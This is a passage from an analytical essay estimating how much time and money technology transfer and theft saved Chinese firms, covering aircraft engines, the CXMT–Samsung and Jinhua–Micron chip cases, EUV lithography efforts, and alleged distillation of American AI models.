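China's military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, measured in 2015 dollars. Chinese companies worked with most of the world's major aerospace manufacturers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from 2014, calls foreign direct investment China's largest source of technology transfer and links better manufacturing to skills transfer. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of China's current military capability to absorbing foreign technology. That includes purchases, licenses and joint ventures as well as theft, and the report gives no separate figure for espionage.

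Engines are the best evidence that Chinese engineers needed practice. They had foreign specimens and licenses for decades, but their own engines became reliable only after they had built, tested and repaired many of them. They probably needed the foreign engines too, since designers can learn from a working example what is achievable and measure their own work against it. But reliable production came so long after they first had access to foreign engines that this access cannot have determined when it began.

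Theft probably helped more with airframes, test planning and components, where a drawing or a list of tests can spare engineers some mistakes. It could plausibly have saved a year or two on that work for the J-20 and the J-35, and perhaps somewhat more for the Y-20, because Su's group had broad access to C-17 files. These estimates are rough because no published Chinese schedule shows what the designers planned before they had the files.

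## Trade-secret theft in memory chips and chipmaking, 2000s–2026

Memory chips, like jet engines, are hard to copy because examining a finished one reveals little about how the factory made it. But chipmakers write down much of the process, and the engineers who know the rest can change employers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which started up in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016, hired engineers from Samsung. South Korean prosecutors say one of them brought handwritten notes on Samsung's newest process. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. A partner of Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese company, took similar secrets from the American memory maker Micron, but Jinhua's factory stalled when the US government cut off its supply of equipment.

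### What a chip recipe contains

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, and etch away the unprotected parts of the film. Other steps clean the wafer, heat it, or fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. A process recipe lists every step in order, with the machine and settings for each. Samsung's recipe has roughly 600 steps and specifies temperatures and pressures, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology*. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* reports that the notes also covered gas-flow ratios and photoresist settings.

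A recipe takes years to develop because nearly every step has to work almost perfectly. Suppose each of 600 steps independently ruins 1% of the chips. The share that survives is

0.99^600 ≈ 0.2%.

If each step ruins only 0.1%, about 55% survive. Engineers have to find settings that keep losses that low at every step, and changing one step often upsets a later one. A wafer typically spends two to three months in the factory. Engineers can test short groups of steps faster and run several trials at once, but they learn whether the whole sequence works only when finished chips come out. A recipe that spares a follower eight full trials in a row therefore saves 16 to 24 months.

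A circuit layout, which shows where the transistors and wires go, is worth less to a thief than a process recipe. A rival can recover most of the layout by buying the chip, grinding it down and photographing each layer. The chip reveals far less about the gas mixtures and temperatures used to make it, and nothing about the settings its makers tried and rejected. A layout also has to suit the factory's process, as East German engineers found when Western layouts did not fit their equipment. Recipes are also written for particular machines, so a follower gains most from one if it can buy the same machines.

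### SMIC and TSMC

Richard Chang, a veteran of the American and Taiwanese chip industries, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 to manufacture chips that other companies design. SMIC modeled itself on TSMC, the Taiwanese leader in that business, and hired more than a hundred TSMC employees. TSMC sued in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had asked some of them to bring process secrets. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC was still using its secrets, and a California jury found against SMIC in November 2009. In a second settlement, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, and Chang resigned.

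The industry names each generation of chips after a length that once described its smallest features. The approximate dates when the two companies began volume production show how far behind SMIC was.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 nm | 1999 | 2002 | 3 years |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2005–06 | 1–2 years |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009–10 | 3–4 years |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
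| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3–4 years |

SMIC came closest to TSMC at 90 nm, around the time of the first settlement, and then fell further behind. That would fit with TSMC's secrets having helped SMIC and then become harder to get, but SMIC was also losing money and each new generation cost more than the last, so the lawsuits may not explain much of the change. In 2007 SMIC licensed a 45 nm process from IBM, but it still reached that generation about three years after TSMC. SMIC could stay within three or four years of TSMC without a stolen process, but it did not catch up through either theft or licensing.

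SMIC also kept hiring, and in 2017 it recruited Liang Mong-song, formerly a senior research executive at TSMC and then at Samsung. Two years later it began making 14 nm chips.

### Why Fujian Jinhua stalled

In 2016 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-owned company. UMC had little recent experience of making DRAM, and it hired people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, one of whom had downloaded about 900 confidential files before resigning, according to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026). In 2018 the United States indicted both companies and three individuals, and sued to keep products made with Micron's trade secrets out of the country (US Department of Justice, 2018). UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua denied the charges, and in 2024 a judge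 acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

The verdict hardly affected Jinhua's schedule, because US export controls had already stalled the company. In October 2018, days before the indictment became public, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a license. Engineers from American equipment makers stopped installing machines at its plant and left, and UMC suspended the project. Jinhua had nearly finished a factory costing more than $5 billion but could not start large-scale production. It reportedly sold some older types of memory years later, but it never became a serious rival to Micron.

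Micron's files could have saved UMC's engineers years of trials and still not brought Jinhua's production forward, because its timing depended on machines Jinhua did not have. Jinhua also lost UMC's engineers, though, so the case does not show how much the machines alone would have helped.

South Korean prosecutors have accused a former chip executive named Choi of stealing blueprints and cleanroom data to build a replica of a Samsung factory in the Chinese city of Xi'an, the Asia Business Daily reports. The promised investment fell through and the replica was never built.

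### How CXMT got Samsung's recipe

CXMT could buy most of the machines it needed, but it started with very little else. A former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon testified that it had no basic laboratory facilities and did not at first intend to do its own research. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to make DRAM with an 18 nm process. Prosecutors say that a plan called Project Hefei, drawn up that August, gave CXMT until September to obtain Samsung's recipe and until October to hire key engineers (Dexter 2026, a Russian summary of the Korean court reports).

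Jeon had worked at Samsung for 28 years, estimating the cost of factory equipment, and did the same job at CXMT. Jeon said the engineers' first recipe was poor. Chae (2026), summarizing a report by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo for WikiTree, writes that it improved after the arrival of an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18 nm process. Investigators found that in September 2016 Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages. CXMT then quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterward. Lee (2026), reporting on the appeal for ZDNet Korea, writes that prosecutors told the court the recipe had grown from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion-implanting machines. Some news reports say that Jeon copied the notes, but the appeal court found that Jeon had not worked directly on development.

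The notes covered some 600 steps in twelve pages, about 50 steps a page, so they must have been terse and would have been of limited use to someone who had never worked in a Samsung factory. But Park could explain them, and many of his colleagues at CXMT had run similar machines at Samsung. When a step went wrong, they could probably guess what the notes had left out, whereas an East German engineer working from a Stasi document had nobody to ask.

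The engineers' experience was apparently not enough without the notes, either. Prosecutors say that CXMT first tried to rebuild the process from what its recruits knew, and failed. Jeon claimed at the first trial that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but told the appeal court that they could not. His later claim is easy to believe, since most engineers specialize in one type of step and nobody remembers the settings for 600 steps.

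Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had stolen the recipe, and say they developed the process by pooling their experience. The prosecutors' best evidence against this account is CXMT's documents, which reportedly contained Samsung's internal labels and comments. In 2022, while looking into a different leak, investigators also found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server.

Moving people was expensive. CXMT offered recruits at least twice their old salaries after tax, and prosecutors say that members of a later development team received 1.5 to 3 billion won each (roughly $1–2 million) over four to six years. The company also tried to hide them. Executives referred to Samsung as "Yellow Mountain", and some Koreans joined through a fertilizer company. Staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korean intelligence were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols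 on the messaging app WeChat if they were arrested.

### The verdicts so far

South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim in January 2024 and Jeon in May 2025, according to DIGITIMES. They announced charges against ten people on December 23, 2025 (Diep Anh, 2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). Jin (2026) gives the latest status of the case against the largest group of defendants in ZDNet Korea's report on the closing hearing.

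| Defendant | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim | Led CXMT's first development team | Seven years in prison, cut to six on appeal; the Supreme Court sent the case back in February 2026 |
| Jeon | Planned equipment purchases | Seven years in April 2026, cut to five on appeal in October |
| Park | Brought the notes | In hiding in China, wanted through Interpol |
| Six former Samsung employees tried together | Took part in the leak or in later development | Prosecutors want 3 to 15 years; ruling due February 17, 2027 |

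The Supreme Court faulted the appeal court for failing to judge separately whether Kim had acquired, used and passed on trade secrets, but it did not clear Kim.

Two of the six defendants made their final arguments on December 3, 2026. One was the only specialist on CXMT's Korean team at the time in lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Defense lawyers said other people had all the lithography information before this engineer arrived, and there was no e-mail, message or file record of the engineer handling it. The other defendant's lawyer said their client had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 of the 615 steps, and nobody had tested the diagrams in production. If these claims are true, the recipe was largely complete before some of the engineers joined, which would help them in court but make the stolen notes look more important.

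### How much time CXMT saved

Jeon testified to being "100%" certain that CXMT was using Samsung's recipe, because Jeon thought no company would have placed a 2018 equipment order for about 1.5 trillion won ($1.1 billion) without a recipe that was sure to work. This testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Jeon inferred the copying from a budget, claimed to know nothing about the 18 nm process itself, and received a shorter sentence partly for helping the prosecution.

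But the testimony does explain how a recipe can let production start sooner. A company developing its own process does not know which machines it will need until its trials succeed, so it may buy the wrong ones if it orders early. With a proven recipe, it can order equipment while it works on the process. Accounts differ on how much CXMT ordered at once. Chae describes the purchase as everything needed for the planned output, while Jin describes this kind of order as the minimum set of machines for trial production.

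No official estimate of the years saved seems to have been published. Samsung took about five years to develop the process, according to TechSpot. CXMT began mass production at 18 nm in 2023, about seven years after Park copied the notes. CXMT's imitation therefore took about 140% as long as Samsung's innovation, by the measure that Mansfield and his colleagues used for ordinary firms. The notes could still have helped, because Samsung began with decades of experience, while CXMT had to build a company and a factory as well as a process.

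CXMT also acquired DRAM patents that came from the German company Qimonda, and hired people from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory industry, so it might have reached 18 nm eventually without Park. If it would otherwise have needed about as long as Samsung to work out the recipe, and the notes spared it between half and most of that work, they saved roughly two to four years. This is only a guess, and it is too high if the factory or the machines held up production for part of that time.

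### The victim's loss and the follower's saving

The sums in court cases and news reports are often much larger than anything the follower could have saved.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) | What Samsung spent on developing the process |
| 5 trillion won | Prosecutors' estimate of Samsung's lost sales in one year |
| Tens of trillions of won | Prosecutors' estimate of the damage to South Korea's economy |
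| Up to $8.75 billion | US prosecutors' valuation of Micron's secrets |
| $845 million | A 2019 American judgment for ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, against a former engineer |

Samsung's development spending is the closest measure of what CXMT saved, but it may be too high. CXMT might have spent less than Samsung to develop the process itself, because it already knew that an 18 nm process was possible and could hire people who had seen one. It also had to pay to adapt the recipe to its own factory and to employ its recruits, and both costs reduce the saving.

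The estimate of Samsung's lost sales reflects more than the stolen recipe, because CXMT also used expensive factories and state money to win those customers. Prosecutors put local-government investment in CXMT at 2.6 trillion won, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China*. If CXMT would have entered the market a few years later anyway, the theft accounts only for the sales Samsung lost in the meantime. Lost sales also overstate lost profit, since Samsung would have had to pay to make the chips. The year the estimate covers is uncertain, because Chae gives 2024 and domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* gives 2025.

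A leader can lose far more from a theft than the follower saves. If a stolen recipe gets a follower into the market a year earlier, when memory prices are high, the leader may lose billions in sales while the follower saves one year of research. The secrets in the Jinhua case were valued at $8.75 billion, but Jinhua gained almost no time and Micron lost few sales to it. The judgment for ASML was also worth less than it seems. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

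Son and colleagues, who want harsher sentences, propose that courts separately consider the rival's savings in development time and cost, the victim's loss of market share and the offender's profits. This would also produce better evidence on what theft saves. At present, courts rarely need to ask when the follower would have succeeded on its own.

### CXMT against Samsung in 2026

CXMT's share of the DRAM market grew from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures Son and colleagues cite from the research firm Omdia. Its technology is still behind. Until recently it used a process of roughly 16 nm, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026), while the leading processes draw lines just over 10 nm wide. CXMT would like to use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer patterns than the older kind,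 but export restrictions stop it from buying them.

In October 2026 CXMT announced a way around part of this problem. Engineers express the area of a memory cell as a multiple of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line the factory can draw. Standard cells occupy 6F². CXMT said that by the end of the year it would launch server memory with cells of 4F², which stand the transistor upright to save a third of the area. At 16 nm, such a cell would measure

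4 × 16² = 1,024 square nanometers.

A standard 6F² cell also has an area of 1,024 nm² when F is √(1,024 ÷ 6), or about 13 nm. Companies that can already draw finer lines than that may have equally small cells without changing the design. CXMT's plan would therefore do more to help it catch up than to put it ahead. Jie (2026), in *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?*, adds that the new design needs more processing steps and that low yields could cancel the benefit. Samsung showed a working prototype of its own in February 2026.

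After the announcement, Samsung's shares fell 7% in a day and those of SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, fell 10%, though worries about AI spending also contributed. Park's notes from 2016 described a process with the older kind of cell, and CXMT says it designed the new cell's transistor itself. If so, a company that reportedly began without laboratories can now do original research, as Soviet aircraft factories could after they had copied the B-29.

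### Machines and the people who build them

Suppliers of chipmaking equipment can also gain from a chipmaker's trade secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets from its two-nanometer process, then its most advanced. One of them had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and allegedly obtained the information from the other two. Prosecutors said the aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for two-nanometer production. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit. Tokyo Electron said it had found no sign that the information had reached other companies.

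Tokyo Electron already knew how to build such machines, so it could have used even a little information immediately. It could have saved some rounds of testing with a customer. It could not have made two-nanometer chips with the secrets and had no reason to try.

Chinese engineers face a much larger task with EUV lithography. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, for around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it, some under false names. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

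Those people said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. About 100 recent graduates also take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The filming is presumably meant to record tacit knowledge, since it shows how someone handles a part as well as what the part looks like.

The machine's optics are holding the project back. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and each takes months to make. Chinese institutes have made their own, but these still need much refinement, and former ASML employees cannot solve the problem because ASML does not make the mirrors itself. The project also relies partly on components from older ASML machines and restricted parts from Japan. These may be enough for one prototype, but a chip industry needs many machines and a steady supply of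 spares. According to Asia Times, China has two teams developing light sources in parallel, which costs more but reduces the risk that one failure stops the project.

ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. If China does the same between 2025 and 2030, it will have taken five. Former employees could not account for all of the 13-year difference, because ASML spent much of its time finding out whether EUV lithography could work commercially at all, and anyone starting now knows that it can. The 2030 date is a forecast by people involved in the project, and ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years". In October 2026, Nam reported that CXMT's lack of EUV machines still limited how far it could shrink its chips.

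## Training AI models on a rival's outputs, 2024–2026

Unlike CXMT, which needed Samsung's notes and people who could explain them, an AI developer can copy some of a rival's abilities just by training on the answers the rival's product gives, a method known as distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Nobody has measured how much it saved them. The most careful public estimate is that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, which might save six to ten months.

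### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

To distill, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), collects its answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains a weaker model (the student) to predict the remaining answers token by token.

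The word originally had a narrower meaning, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. In the 2015 method of that name, the student learns to match all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Training then minimizes

loss = −(0.90 ln q₁ + 0.08 ln q₂ + 0.02 ln q₃),

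where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the student's probabilities for the three cities. A developer who has only the teacher's text, "Canberra", minimizes −ln q₁. Both methods teach the right answer, but only the first also shows that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Outsiders usually get just the text, so each example teaches their student less.

The teacher can also clean up training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against the practice. Grading matters most on long tasks. Any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether a program still works after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable one.

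Distillation is routine. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Chinese cases are disputed because the American developers did not give permission. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers, such as laying out a proof or fixing a program. It does not give the follower the teacher model's weights, or the training methods and chips of the company that built it. The follower still needs a good model of its own to start from and engineers who can train it.

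### What a student gains

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, along with smaller models it had trained on R1's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

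| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model solved most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA, where each question has four options, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Small models can store less scientific knowledge, and a few billion tokens of worked answers can't supply much of it.

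DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled version. So a follower with a decent model can improve it more by training on a stronger model's answers than by doing a lot of reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's researchers thought that surpassing existing models might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

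Epoch AI looked for evidence on a wider range of tasks and found it patchy. Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch guessed from such cases, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities by several times. The reduction can be much larger on single benchmarks, and is over a hundredfold on MATH.

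OpenAI had full access to the models it distilled because they were its own, so an outsider might gain less. The mini models also do worse at recalling facts than the models they were distilled from. Epoch suspects that distilled models are more likely than others to do well on familiar benchmarks and disappoint on other tasks. CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. Distillation could produce that pattern, but CNAS acknowledges that a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills could too.

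### The allegations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) was the first detailed accusation, a year later, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced some of the requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. In a June 10, 2026 letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

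On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that named six Chinese AI companies and alleged "systematic" distillation of U.S. AI models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*; CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Allegation in the joint advisory |
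| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Distilled 18 American models for its Kimi models, from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Took reasoning steps and data for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | No figure | Took reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
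| Z.AI | No figure | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, and said they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its new model, Kimi K3, on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

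The accusers have good information because they can see the requests, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those limits. No court has tested the accusers' evidence, whereas Korean courts did test the evidence against CXMT's recruits. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) cites a Chinese specialist who said that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

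### What the Chinese side says

The companies have said little, but the Chinese government has responded for them. None of the six answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Anthropic's letter. After the advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's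 *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce took a slightly awkward position in its July statement on Kimi K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that everyone distills, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes.

White House officials said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the charge reckless and noted that nobody owns a copyright in a model's output.

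Xian's dates are good evidence that Fable's answers did not shape most of K3's training. They don't rule out a late contribution, because fine-tuning on a few billion tokens can take days. They also have no bearing on the older American models that Moonshot allegedly used from mid-2025.

Release dates also weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and another model. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions.

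### How much material the companies got

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company benefited. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain 270 to 720 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, so MiniMax and Alibaba would have had far more than they needed for one round of distillation.

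DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, however, would come to only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that CNAS estimates for R1's whole set of worked examples. CNAS divides the total for the three companies evenly and concludes that each share exceeds that set "by orders of magnitude". An even share would be only about 8 to 21 times as large, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for almost 80%. DeepSeek may have obtained much more from other American developers, or from Anthropic without being noticed, but the exchanges Anthropic reported could not by themselves account for DeepSeek's success.

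### Why budgets do not show the saving

DeepSeek became famous partly for its low reported training cost. It said that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million hours of processor time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* notes that DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared it with an American company's total spending.

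The agencies objected in their advisory that the $5.6 million also leaves out the cost of distilled data. The objection is fair with regard to the value of the teacher model's answers, but buying them would have cost little. At $10 per million tokens, for example, 4 billion tokens cost $40,000 and 100 billion cost $1 million. The expensive part was the research that made the teacher able to give good answers, and the leader had already paid for that.

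An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows what goes wrong when people subtract one company's budget from another's.

| | Leader | Follower using the leader's outputs | Same follower alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments | 400 | 80 | 110 |
| Staff and data | 200 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 700 | 150 | 210 |

Subtracting the cost of the follower's final training run from the leader's total cost, as many did with DeepSeek, gives an apparent saving of $680 million. Subtracting the follower's total cost instead gives $550 million. But distillation saved only $60 million, the difference between the last two columns. The rest of the gap exists because the follower trains a smaller model, pays lower salaries and learns from published research. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic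 and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Only the follower could estimate the figures in the last column. Measuring the saving directly would require training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Available accounts suggest that distillation still leaves a lot of research to do. Epoch reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If distillation had replaced most of their research, one would expect the opposite.

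Followers also save some of the work by knowing what is possible, as makers of atomic bombs did after Hiroshima. OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. A company that close to the leader has little need to train on the leader's outputs.

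### From computing power to months

Epoch's estimate can be turned into a rough time saving. Suppose a follower's effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor g each year. If distillation does the work of k times as much computing power, then

time saved = ln k ÷ ln g years.

With a threefold gain (k = 3) and tenfold yearly growth, the follower saves 0.48 years, or about six months. With fourfold growth, it saves 0.79 years, or nine and a half months. The growth rates are assumptions, and the calculation treats computing power as the only constraint on the follower's progress. A follower held up by a shortage of engineers would save less.

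The saving also doesn't add up from one generation to the next, because the follower gets roughly the same head start each time.

### How far the followers trail

This saving would have to explain a lag of only several months. In January 2026 Epoch calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It combined many benchmarks into one scale and measured how long Chinese models took to match each level of performance that American models had reached.

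Government evaluators have reported similar or somewhat worse results for the followers. In a December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute cited outside data putting open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to eight months behind closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than they did.

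These measurements all predate Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* ranked K3 among the strongest systems but found no proof that it had passed the American leaders. The gap also varies by skill. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. But Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said the overall gap may be widening.

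### Whether distillation explains the small gap

If distillation saves Chinese developers six to ten months and their lag is about seven, they would be more than a year behind without it. That is possible, but the history doesn't clearly support it. The alleged campaigns began in late 2024, so a benefit that large should have visibly shortened the lag in 2025. Epoch found in an April 2026 essay that the lag had not changed much. Export controls on chips may have slowed Chinese companies about as much as distillation helped them, or distillation may matter less than its critics think. Epoch attributes the steady lag to a steady gap in computing power.

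CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distilling unless it was worthwhile. Their effort shows that they expected a benefit, but the benefit need not have been large, because the answers cost little. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's answers are a very good way to start training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack the large stores of data that firms like ByteDance have. Cutting off American models would not end distillation, because Chinese developers could also learn from each other. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that good open-weight models are now convenient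 teachers.

### Catching up without overtaking

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent stated the opposing view most strongly in September 2026: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

Epoch AI argues more carefully that a follower can close a large gap in computing power only with something that helps it much more than it helps the leader. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. New methods don't give followers enough of an advantage, because the leader can read their papers and has more chips for testing ideas. Distillation does help the follower more, but its several-fold benefit is smaller than the tenfold gap in spending. The follower also has to train its own model after the teacher model appears. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to work on its next model. The leader can also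 keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers.

The Soviet ES computers fell behind IBM because their designers had to wait for each new IBM generation before copying it. Companies that distill a rival's AI model must also wait for its release, but the delay is short. The Soviets needed seven or eight years to copy a generation, while MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to Anthropic. A follower can also spend the computing power it saves through distillation on its own research.

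A model trained on a rival's outputs can still surpass that rival, because it can improve further through reinforcement learning and learn from several models with different strengths. Epoch thinks that staying close makes it easier for a follower to overtake later if it finds a better method or gets more chips. It expects neither soon, because export controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips should keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years.

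## What stolen model weights would save a follower

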